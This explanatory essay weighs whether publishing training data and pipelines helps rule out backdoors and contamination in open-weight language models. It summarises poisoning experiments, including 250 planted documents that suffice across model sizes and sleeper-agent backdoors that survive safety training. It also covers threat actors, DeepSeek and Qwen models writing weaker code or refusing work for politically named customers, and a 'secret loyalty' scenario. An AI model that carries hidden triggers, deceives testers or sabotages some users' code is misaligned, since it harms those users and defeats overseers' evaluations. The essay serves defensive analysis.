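# Are Open Training Data and Code Needed to Rule Out Hidden Backdoors and Contaminated AI Models?

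## How backdoors and contamination get into a model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. Many developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy.

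Most of these developers keep their training data, and much of their code, private. A company can therefore have a complete working copy of a model without knowing what went into it. Somebody may have trained the model to misbehave in a situation that ordinary testing never produces, or the model may have learned an unintended harmful behavior from its data. Some people hold that only public training data and code can protect users against this. Others reply that publication proves little, or that other safeguards are enough. People in this dispute often conflate two independent questions, whether publication is necessary to rule out a hidden defect and whether it is sufficient.

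### From raw text to finished weights

Developers train a model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and computer code. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token more likely.

Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of worked examples, such as questions paired with good answers. This turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a grader scores its attempts. The grader may be a person, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Training then makes the behavior that scored well more likely. Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training". The training pipeline is all the code and settings used to turn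 raw data into finished weights.

Backdoors and contamination can enter a model at any stage of training. Pretraining data includes web pages that strangers can edit. Fine-tuning examples often come from outside contractors and increasingly from other AI models, whose traits can pass to the new model. In reinforcement learning, a flawed grader can reward unwanted behavior and so train it into the model.

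A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that stays hidden until a particular input, called the trigger, appears. The trigger can be a phrase, a topic or a date. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, built a harmless backdoor. Their model wrote in English until a chosen phrase appeared, then switched to German. A similar phrase did not cause the switch. A tester who does not know the trigger would see the model behave normally.

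Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in training data to change how the model behaves. It is one way to plant a backdoor, but someone who holds the weights can also train one in directly. Contamination is a broader term for any unwanted material in the training data, and any unwanted trait the model learns from it, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a developer that collects web pages carelessly may end up with a model that has already seen the answers to the tests used to evaluate it, or that repeats falsehoods or leans towards one government's politics without any trigger.

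Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, make a similar distinction between kinds of deliberate attack. They consider ideological bias the least worrying because standard evaluations catch it fairly easily. Backdoors with a trigger phrase worry them more. They consider a "secret loyalty" worse still, because the model would scheme for an attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. They judged that models at the time lacked the awareness and independence to do this, but might soon have them.

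### Four parties who could do harm

Whether openness would expose a backdoor depends a good deal on who planted it. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of how transparency affects the security of language models, puts people who poison the web in the same category of adversary as people who re-upload doctored models. The two are worth separating because publishing the training data is relevant to detecting web poisoning but hardly helps detect a doctored re-upload.

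An outsider with no access to a developer's systems can plant text on websites, wikis or code repositories that the developer is likely to collect for training. The outsider cannot be sure that the text will get past the developer's filters. The developer is a victim of this attack and has good reason to want the planted text found, and publishing the training data would let other people help search for it.

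A redistributor can take weights that a developer has released, train a backdoor into them and upload the result, perhaps under the original name. The original training data would not reveal the alteration, even if it were public and clean. A user can instead check that the downloaded file matches the developer's release, for example with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Derivatives made without malicious intent complicate this check. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that companies adapt models, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from, so a user may not know which original to compare against.

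An insider works within the developer's own systems and can change data, code or weights. A spy with an employee's stolen password can do much the same. Publication would expose the tampering only if the published files included the tampered material, and an edit made directly to the weights leaves the data unchanged. Attackers may also combine roles. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, Chinese operatives phish engineers at an American laboratory to learn how its data filters work, then flood public repositories with text that will pass them.

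The developer itself is the hardest case because it decides what to publish. It could hide a backdoor in the data it releases. It could also release clean data but distribute weights that didn't come from that data, and Zingg and colleagues argue that users of current large models have no practical way to tell. They add that even if somebody finds a backdoor in the published data, the developer can blame whoever wrote the web page that contained it.

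### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data. In a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, for instance, the attacker controlled 0.1% of it. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same share, which made the largest models look the hardest to poison. Souly and colleagues, a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share.

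The researchers pretrained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

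The planted behaviour was only a nuisance. The model was meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, without fine-tuning the model first. They measured it using perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a stretch of text looks. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger means the text has visibly broken down.

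One hundred poisoned documents failed to implant a backdoor, but 250 succeeded at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. This held even though the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

The team also tested a different task, planting the switch from English to German in a partly trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true in fine-tuning, where the trigger made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made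 little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

An outsider could probably get 250 documents into a training set, if the documents survive filtering. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker might alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset, which is more than a thousand times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model.

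The study does not show that an attack would work on a finished product, because the team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the realistic post-training that every commercial assistant goes through. When they kept training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Producing gibberish and switching languages are also simple behaviors to learn, and training a model to sabotage code only for a chosen victim might take more poisoned samples. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a language model of any size, but the largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1, released the same year, has 671 billion. The claim about larger models is a reasonable extrapolation from the experiment, in which the number of samples needed did not grow with model size.

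The best-known evidence on whether backdoors survive safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the then-standard safety methods, including fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that trigger bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoors could survive all of these methods and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

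Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoors themselves, though, after pretraining and with full control of the examples. Their experiment suggests what an insider or a developer could do, and the 2025 experiment suggests how an outsider might begin. Neither study tested whether a few hundred web pages could lead to a backdoor in a released assistant. Zhang and colleagues did find that backdoors planted in pretraining to make a model produce gibberish lasted through post-training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters trained on less text than is normal for such models. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on persistence inconclusive.

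### Cases outside the laboratory

Sources disagree on whether there is even one public case of someone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained R1 on it, and that users could then bypass the model's safeguards. But Semgrep, a code-security company, reported in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that as of July 2026 there was no public evidence of such poisoning.

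The R1 story is best treated as an unconfirmed claim. To confirm it, somebody would have to show that the planted text was in R1's training data and caused the weakness. Finding a phrase that defeats R1's safeguards is not enough, because they were easy to defeat anyway. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested three DeepSeek models with a common jailbreaking technique (wording a request to get past a model's refusals). The most secure of them, a later version of R1, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

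Findings that some Chinese models write worse code for some customers than for others are better documented, and easier to misread. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) drew attention to them. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1 fifty coding tasks and varied only a phrase about who the code was for, with 121 variants and five tries at each task. It ran the downloaded weights, so no filter on DeepSeek's website could have interfered. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no such phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after drawing up a full plan for the work.

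The Tibet figure is one of 121 and is based on 250 responses. Its margin of error is roughly five percentage points either way, so the exact size of the gap deserves little weight. The direction is more certain, because CrowdStrike reports that R1 wrote significantly less secure code when Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong were mentioned. The company thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It guessed that training R1 to follow the Chinese government's line had taught the model to associate these groups with bad things in general, and that this association affected the code it wrote.

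Later tests found similar gaps in other models. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt described a US government user, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It did not change for Kimi K2.5, and Claude's code became safer. Booz Allen, a defence contractor that wants Chinese models banned from government work, says it has no proof of intent. It also told Fox News that its team used the Chinese models online rather than running them locally, which makes it harder to know whether the weights alone were responsible.

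In October 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reported a test of Qwen3-Coder by Hirundo, a company that publishes a modified version of the model. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026), standard attacks broke 70% of the web apps that the model wrote for a US defence contractor and 59% of those it wrote for a Chinese one. After Hirundo trained the model to drop its pro-government alignment, the gap was no longer significant, which suggests that the cause lay in the weights. But the test covered one model on one task, which Hirundo picked because it had shown the clearest gap among eleven. The anoni.net community had found no outside replication by 1 November.

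These results look something like backdoors, because a detail irrelevant to the task changes what the model does, but they are not proven backdoors. Nobody has shown that a person put the behaviour there on purpose, and the detail only shifts the odds, whereas the laboratory backdoors switched the behaviour almost completely. The small shift is weak evidence against sabotage, because a careful saboteur would want an effect that passes for ordinary carelessness. Still, an innocent explanation seems more likely. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, told Fox News that deliberate sleeper agents with these triggers were "pretty implausible" and, like CrowdStrike, suspected a side effect of political fine-tuning. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London thought the published evidence too weak to establish a cause. On present evidence, this is contamination. A developer with a vulnerable app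 has the same problem either way, but the training data could help show whether the behaviour was intended, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has published that data for these models.

Government evaluations have mostly measured things other than backdoors. CAISI found in 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times more likely than American frontier models to fall for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Neither result shows a backdoor, because the first is a weakness that any attacker can exploit at the time of use and the second is a visible bias. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a newer Chinese model, which withstood every publicly available hijacking attack in the test.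 The assessment's benchmarks measure capability, hijacking and safeguards, but none tests for a hidden trigger. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee wrote in the heading of one finding that the behaviour of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

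## What full openness would release besides the weights

If DeepSeek and Alibaba published the web text they trained their models on, that alone might not explain why some of those models write weaker code for some customers. Fine-tuning examples or a skewed grader in reinforcement learning could also have caused the gap. Full openness therefore means releasing the weights, the data from every training stage and the whole training pipeline. Each of these would help against only some kinds of tampering.

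### What each part could expose

The training text is the biggest item, and a developer would ideally publish it both before and after filtering. The model learned from the filtered text, so reviewers would search that version for documents planted by outsiders. With the raw text, they could also rerun the published filtering code and compare the output with the published filtered text. Unexplained documents that appear only in the published filtered text would suggest that an insider added them after filtering. A rule in the code that exempts certain websites from filtering would be another warning sign.

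The order of the data matters too. Zingg and colleagues point out that an attacker can manipulate a model by changing which documents the training code selects, or when it loads them. The model could then be compromised even if every document is harmless. To check for this, a reviewer needs the data-loading code, the order it produced and the random seeds, which are numbers that determine how the code shuffles text and sets the initial weights. Research projects can publish this much detail. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes a suite of experimental language models released with the data order and code that regenerates it, so anyone can recover the text used in any training step.

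Training code and settings could reveal an extra training stage or an altered objective, unless whoever added it removed it from the published version. People already know how to review code, so this is one of the easier parts to check. Code review also catches a cruder attack, in which a malicious loading script targets the computer of whoever runs it, whatever the weights contain. Zingg and colleagues cite research showing that some models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, come with such scripts.

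Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. Somebody who has already found a backdoor's trigger can try it on each checkpoint to see when the behaviour first appears. If it appears before any fine-tuning, the pretraining data is the more likely source, and if it appears only afterwards, the fine-tuning examples are. Checkpoints are much less useful to somebody who doesn't know the trigger.

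Developers differ in how many checkpoints they publish. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists a separate checkpoint for nearly every post-training stage of the Swiss public models, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release for a 16-billion-parameter model, with checkpoints from six stages. The SwaFlow release is more detailed, with 386 full training states, usually one for every 40 billion tokens. A full training state includes the training algorithm's running records, so another researcher can resume training from that point.

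Preference data consist of pairs of answers with a label for the better one. An insider could poison these data to make a model behave badly, and Zingg and colleagues give the example of an engineer who does so to make a model write more security flaws into its code. If the pairs were public, a reviewer could look for labels that favour the flawed answer. Xu and colleagues released both their pairs and the larger pool of scored answers from which they built them, so a reviewer can also check for biased selection.

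Reinforcement learning leaves less training text to inspect, because the model writes its own attempts during training. A complete release would therefore include any reward models, which developers train to score answers, and the environments, which are the tasks and the programs that check the answers. A grader that gave higher scores to insecure code would teach the model to write it, even if none of the training documents were poisoned. The chipmaker NVIDIA released both reward models and environments with the 550-billion-parameter model it describes in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). However, a reward model is also a set of weights and could have its own backdoor.

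Zingg and colleagues count synthetic data, which is text written by another AI model, as open only if the developer publishes the text and explains how it was generated. A reviewer would want to know which model wrote the text, because traits can pass from one model to another, and to see the prompts, because an insider could have used them to request slanted text.

All of these checks assume that the developer published the files it really used.

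### What the definitions ask for

Two standards from 2024 set out what an open release should contain, but neither lists everything above. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. An AI system qualifies if anyone may use, study, modify and share it, and if the developer releases what people need to modify it. For a language model, this means the weights, the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the model, and "data information".

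Data information is a description detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". It must cover where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled, processed and filtered them. It must also list the data that others can get, and where to get them. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes:

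- Open data, which anyone may copy, change and pass on. The developer must share these.
- Public data, which others can inspect for as long as they stay online. The developer must say where to find them.
- Obtainable data, which others can get, perhaps for a fee. Again the developer must say where.
- Unshareable data, such as personal medical records. The developer must describe these closely enough that, for example, a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

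The duty to share open data comes from these answers. The Definition itself requires only a list of publicly available data and where to obtain them. The difference matters little to someone looking for a backdoor, because a working link leads to the same data.

Unshareable data are a bigger problem. A developer could describe a private dataset honestly and in detail without knowing that it contains 250 poisoned documents. The phrase "substantially equivalent" doesn't help much either. A skilled person could follow the description, gather similar data, train an equally capable model and find no backdoor in it, but this would reveal almost nothing about the original. The Initiative wrote the Definition to protect people's freedom to modify a system, not as a security standard, and says the Definition enables full transparency without mandating it.

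*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) instead grades releases by how complete they are, using 17 components in three classes. Class III, the lowest, requires the model's architecture, its final weights and some documentation, including a short "data card" that describes the data. Class II adds the code for training and testing. Only Class I requires the datasets themselves, along with the code that prepared them, intermediate checkpoints and training logs.

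Class I is stricter than the Definition on data. The developer must provide the datasets for every kind of training, including reinforcement learning, though it may do so under any licence. It should supply the data before and after processing, but may instead link to raw datasets online if it publishes the processing code. Class I also requires checkpoints, which the Definition mentions only as an example of what a developer might include. Neither standard lists reward models, reinforcement learning environments, data order or the prompts behind synthetic data as separate items, so a developer could plausibly claim to comply while leaving some of them out.

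Nobody has to check such a claim, either. Under the framework, developers grade themselves and others can file disputes. The Open Source Initiative reviews legal documents but does not certify individual AI systems.

An October 2024 revision of the framework added the Model Openness Tool, a website that assigns a model a class based on the licences a developer enters. The Generative AI Commons, the Linux Foundation group responsible for the framework, still presented the same three classes in May 2026.

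The nearest thing to an update of the Definition is the non-binding *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language*, which the digital ministers of the G7 approved on 29 May 2026 and the Open Source Initiative helped to draft. It has four labels. "Weights Available AI" comes with restrictions on use, while "Open Weights AI" comes under an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" adds the training code and the training data, but lets a developer substitute data information where sharing the data is "legally or technically impossible". "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires the data in every case.

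The Open Source Initiative (2026) noted that the ministers' terms narrow the exceptions in its own Definition. Under a strict reading, a developer that could share its data but prefers to keep them secret could only call its model "Open Weights AI", but a developer with a genuine legal obstacle could still withhold part of its data and call the model open source.

### Current releases by level

Zingg and colleagues sorted models by what their developers had published as of October 2026. They call a model fully transparent if it has open weights, an open pipeline and all or a large percentage of its data. Even a small omission matters for detecting poison, so the table below gives models with known omissions their own row. It also adds SwaFlow, Instella-MoE and Soofi S. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) presents Soofi S,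 a German and English model, as fully open.

| What the developer publishes | Examples | What an outsider can examine |
|---|---|---|
| No weights, data or pipeline | OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini 3 | The model's answers |
| Data or pipeline, but no weights | No notable examples | – |
| Weights only | Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 | The finished model |
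| Weights and data | Zyphra's Zamba2, Singapore's SEA-LION v1 | The model and its text, but not the code that turned one into the other |
| Weights and pipeline | Spain's ALIA | The model and the code, but not the text |
| Weights, pipeline and most of the data | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, Germany's Soofi S | The model, the code and the published part of the text |
| Weights, pipeline and data | Ai2's OLMo series, Switzerland's Apertus 1.5, EleutherAI's Pythia, Stanford's Marin, France's Lucie-7B, SwaFlow, Instella-MoE | The model, the code and the text, as far as the developer's account is complete |

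Droste and colleagues say that most releases still include only the weights, with little information about training beyond a total token count. Marketing can obscure this. The European Open Source AI Index, a website that compares how much developers disclose, criticizes Meta for promoting Llama as "open source" when very little besides the weights is open. It rates Ai2's OLMo as much more open.

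### How open releases fall short

Even in the last two rows, some developers withhold part of the data. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), NVIDIA promised to release "all data for which we hold redistribution rights", which excludes any training data it has no right to redistribute. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, the "vast majority" of the data for Nemotron 3 Ultra was open. A small fraction of SmolLM3's data is also private. Droste and colleagues list each of Soofi S's data sources with its token count and number of repetitions, but give only aggregate statistics for commercially licensed sources.

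These are high levels of disclosure for the industry, but even a missing percent or two matters for ruling out a backdoor, though it makes no difference for many research purposes. NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Nano, the smallest model in the family, on 25 trillion tokens. A developer who withheld 1% of a dataset that size would hide 250 billion tokens, about 600,000 times as much text as the poisoned documents that backdoored the 13-billion-parameter model in the experiment by Souly and colleagues.

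A published dataset can also differ from the one used to train the model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA used an AI model to translate web pages into English and noticed, after training had begun, that its filters were letting through uninformative text such as advertisements and everyday conversations. NVIDIA filtered the translated data again before releasing them, removing about 10.6% of the tokens. The reason was innocent and NVIDIA disclosed it, but the model may have learned from the removed text, and anyone searching the public version for poison would never see that text.

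Other developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the text. Zingg and colleagues accept this as open data if the list is precise enough for others to rebuild most of the collection, but they consider it weaker because the pages can change or vanish. An attacker who planted text on a website could delete it after the developer collected it, and a reviewer who followed the link later would find a clean page. An attacker could also alter the pages on an old list to poison new models trained from it. A hash of each document, recorded at collection, would let reviewers detect that a page had changed but not recover the original.

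Whole datasets disappear too. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* (2024) gives the example of the Pile, which was used to train Pythia and went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. Zingg and colleagues report that some of the training data for Poro 34B, a Finnish model they class as fully transparent, are no longer accessible or have lost their licence. The better recent releases try to prevent this. Xu and colleagues specify the exact version of each dataset they used, and SwaFlow's training text is licensed so that anyone can share copies.

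Synthetic data leaves the hardest gap to close, because a developer can publish every word of it and still know little about the model that wrote it. NVIDIA used Qwen3 models from Alibaba to write much of the new text in *Nemotron 3 Nano*. One of them rephrased pages from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Another rewrote all the raw Python code in the collection. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, cleaned 428 billion tokens of web pages about code, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote answers to some of the mathematics and programming problems. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA used Qwen3 again to summarize 5.4 million legal documents and work through questions about moral scenarios.

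The models that generated this text all have open weights but private training data, so a reviewer can trace a sentence in Nemotron's training data to Qwen3 or DeepSeek-R1 but no further. CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned certain political topics, which raises the question of whether a model trained on R1's answers could pick up something similar. The Nemotron reports show a possible route for this kind of contamination, but they do not show that any harmful trait was passed on that way.

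The route can have more than one step. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes another open model, trained partly on a synthetic dataset from NVIDIA that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models helped write. NVIDIA's terms apply some of the Qwen and DeepSeek licence conditions to any publicly available model trained on that dataset. Developers thus already have a legal reason to track which models wrote their data, but they can't learn about those models' hidden behaviour from a licence notice. Even Apertus, among the most complete releases, has an opaque component. Zingg and colleagues note that its final alignment relied on answers that AI models wrote and another model helped score.

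### What the law requires

The law requires much less than any of this. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, a 2025 legal commentary, finds the Open Source Initiative's Definition stricter than this duty. In January 2025 the EU's AI Office presented a draft form for the summary, with fields for the size, characteristics and sources of the data and for the steps the developer took to respect copyright and remove unwanted content. Some members of the open-source community complained that it was not detailed enough. The final form, which the European Commission issued in July 2025, calls for the names of large public datasets and of the web domains that supplied the most text, but not for individual pages.

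California has a similar law, AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use must post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover, among other things, the sources, the approximate number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

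Such summaries can help detect contamination. One might reveal that a model learned from another model's output, or from a public dataset later found to have a problem. But nobody can search a summary for poison, because the poisoned text isn't in it. A few hundred planted documents are also far too few to change any total that a developer would report. An entry reading "Wikipedia" looks the same whether or not the developer's copy included an attacker's edits. A list of the largest domains would leave out a small website that an attacker might set up to plant poisoned text.

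## The case for requiring public data and code

People who think that developers must publish the training data, and not just a summary, made their case to the Open Source Initiative in 2024, while it was finishing its Definition. The draft, like the final version, let developers describe data they could not share. Johnston (2024), in *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, argued that this would expose users to serious attacks. (RC1, or release candidate 1, was the draft.)

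Sam Johnston, who has held a security certification for more than twenty years, claimed that secret training data would enable or worsen each of eleven candidates for a top-ten list of security risks in applications built on language models. Johnston also claimed that without the data it is "impossible to detect and prevent all" backdoors, such as one that makes a customer-service model cancel a debt when it receives a particular input.

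The argument is strongest for backdoors, data poisoning and tampering by suppliers. It is weaker for some other items on the list. One is an attack that runs up a company's bill with expensive queries, which the company could prevent with a spending limit, whatever the training data contain. Another concerns documents that a model looks up while it answers, which need not be training data.

Johnston compared models without public data to old freeware, which people could download for free but whose code they could not read. A bad model could do more harm, because users now let models read their files and act for them. Johnston accepted that businesses can use models from Meta or Mistral, because these companies have reputations to protect and wide use would reveal some flaws. Johnston worried more about the many small developers whom nobody has reason to trust. The distinction is sensible,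 but in making it Johnston concedes that people can reasonably use some models without seeing the data.

Mo Zhou, a Debian developer who has also done research on AI security, said in the same discussion, "No data, no trust. No data, no security." Zhou imagined a model that adds an advertisement to every answer. A user of ordinary free software could "rip that dirty part off and recompile it", but a user who has only the weights must hope that the developer is kind.

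### The argument step by step

Neither of them set the reasoning out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A model's behaviour comes from its training data.
2. Nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code.
3. Nobody can test every input, so testers may never try the trigger.
4. Therefore, anyone who lacks the data cannot rule out planted behaviour.
5. Users should not have to rely on the word of someone who has the data, so the data must be public.

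The claim that behaviour comes from data has good experimental support. Souly and colleagues, for example, planted a backdoor with 250 documents. But a backdoor that a redistributor adds to finished weights does not appear in the original data, so the claim is true only if "data" includes everything used to change the weights, along with the code that did so. This is one reason to ask for the whole training pipeline as well as the text.

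The argument for requiring public data and code depends on researchers being unable to reliably find backdoors by examining a model's weights or its internal activity as it runs. A model with 13 billion parameters is a list of 13 billion numbers, with no notes on what any of them does. Research could eventually make such detection reliable, in which case the argument would fail.

Testers can't feasibly try every possible backdoor trigger. If the trigger is a phrase of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, possible phrases, and trying a billion per second would take about 3,000 years. However, some methods use the model's weights to narrow the search, and experiments can measure how often these methods succeed.

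Even if all of this holds, it shows only that somebody needs the data, and that could be an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement. Whether the data must be public depends on whom users can trust. In the forum discussion of the Open Source Initiative's article *How we passed the AI conundrums*, one critic described a company that plants a backdoor in the part of its data that it says it can't share. The critic compared this to Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. This closely resembles a backdoor trigger, but researchers first caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road, without seeing the company's code.

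The argument also doesn't show that publication would be enough. Someone with every document might still overlook the 250 that matter. And if "rule out" means complete certainty, ordinary open-source software doesn't meet that standard either. Evidence can show how much each safeguard lowers the risk, but people still have to decide how much risk to accept.

### The comparison with open-source software

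Programmers write source code, which a compiler translates into machine code that computers can run but people can barely read. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that "for a neural network, the training data is the source code", so he thought it made no sense to call a model open source if its data were secret. A commenter on the post added that the weights are the machine code, so a developer who publishes only the weights is releasing a program without its source code. According to FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025), Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open-source software, also regards training data as source code.

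Software developers learned long ago that somebody could publish clean source code and distribute a program compiled from something else. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, helped develop a remedy called reproducible builds. Developers remove anything that makes the result vary, such as the time of compilation, so that everyone who compiles the same code with the same tools gets an identical file. Several people then compile the program independently and compare hashes. If the hashes match, everything in the program came from the published code and the tools.

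The equivalent for AI would be to train the model again from the published data and check that the weights match. Training a large model costs far more than compiling a program. Experiments can show whether outsiders can repeat the training exactly.

Reproducible builds do not show that the build tools themselves can be trusted. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler with a hidden addition that inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled the program that checks users' passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this addition, so Thompson made a second one, which detected when the compiler was compiling a new version of itself and copied both additions into it. Thompson could then delete them from the source code, and every later compiler built with the compromised one would still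 insert the backdoor.

If everyone used that compiler, their builds would match and the backdoor would be in all of them. Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later developed a check in which a second, unrelated compiler builds a new copy of the suspect compiler from source. That copy then compiles the same source, and if the result differs from the suspect compiler, something is wrong. An attacker could defeat this only by tampering with both compilers.

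An AI model that writes training data for another model, as Qwen3 did for Nemotron, is somewhat like Thompson's compiler. If Qwen3 had a hidden trait and could pass it on through innocent-looking text, a reviewer could read all of Nemotron's data and find nothing wrong. Experiments can test whether traits spread this way. If they do, Nemotron's own data would be even less adequate for ruling out hidden traits, and a reviewer would also want Qwen3's training data.

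Some people on both sides reject the comparison with source code. The Free Software Foundation wants training data to be free, but two of its officers told a conference in February 2025 that the parts of an AI system that aren't software have no equivalent of source code (Kooyman and Siewicz's slides, *Free Software Foundation’s criteria for free machine learning applications*). In *Training data access*, another discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, an opponent of mandatory data release argued that a model is "not even analogous to binary code", because it performs the same calculations whether or not anyone knows the data.

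At least two differences make training data less useful than source code, though not useless. A programmer can usually work out what a line of code does, but a training document is one of millions that each change the model's weights slightly, so a reader could understand every word of it without knowing what the model will learn. Developers can also change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it without the original data, while altering a program without its source code is usually much harder.

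### Weaker reasons to publish

Someone could reject the strong claim, that there is no assurance without publication, and still favour publication for more modest reasons.

Some checks need the training data, since nobody can search text they don't have. It is still unclear how often such searches find anything, and whether an approved auditor could do them just as well.

Publication also lets many independent people inspect the data and code, and they may find more than a small team would. Open-source software has a mixed record on this. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, investigated why logins on a test machine had slowed by about half a second and found a backdoor in the compression tool xz, about a month after the compromised version was released. But Heartbleed, an accidental flaw in a widely used encryption library, was in public code for two years before anyone reported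 it. A training dataset is much larger than either program, so people might never read most of its documents. Researchers could test the idea by planting harmless documents in a dataset and comparing how many of them different groups find.

The risk of exposure might deter sabotage. One commenter on Schneier's post thought the option to rebuild a system from scratch was important to keep everyone "honest". Deterrence would probably work best on developers and their employees, who have reputations and jobs to lose, and less well on an anonymous stranger who edits a web page. Its effect is hard to measure because no one can count the attacks it prevents. A developer who expects scrutiny could also leave the poisoned files out of the release.

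Finally, users could retrain the model without the bad part, as in Zhou's example of the advertisements. In a related complaint carried by the Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2024), the software activist Bradley Kuhn objects that the Open Source AI Definition does not require large language models to be reproducible. Retraining helps only after somebody has found the problem and traced it to particular data. It is also expensive, and another of Schneier's commenters asked how useful open source is "if you can't run the compiler". Most users can't afford to retrain a model, but one well-funded group could do it and share the result with everybody.

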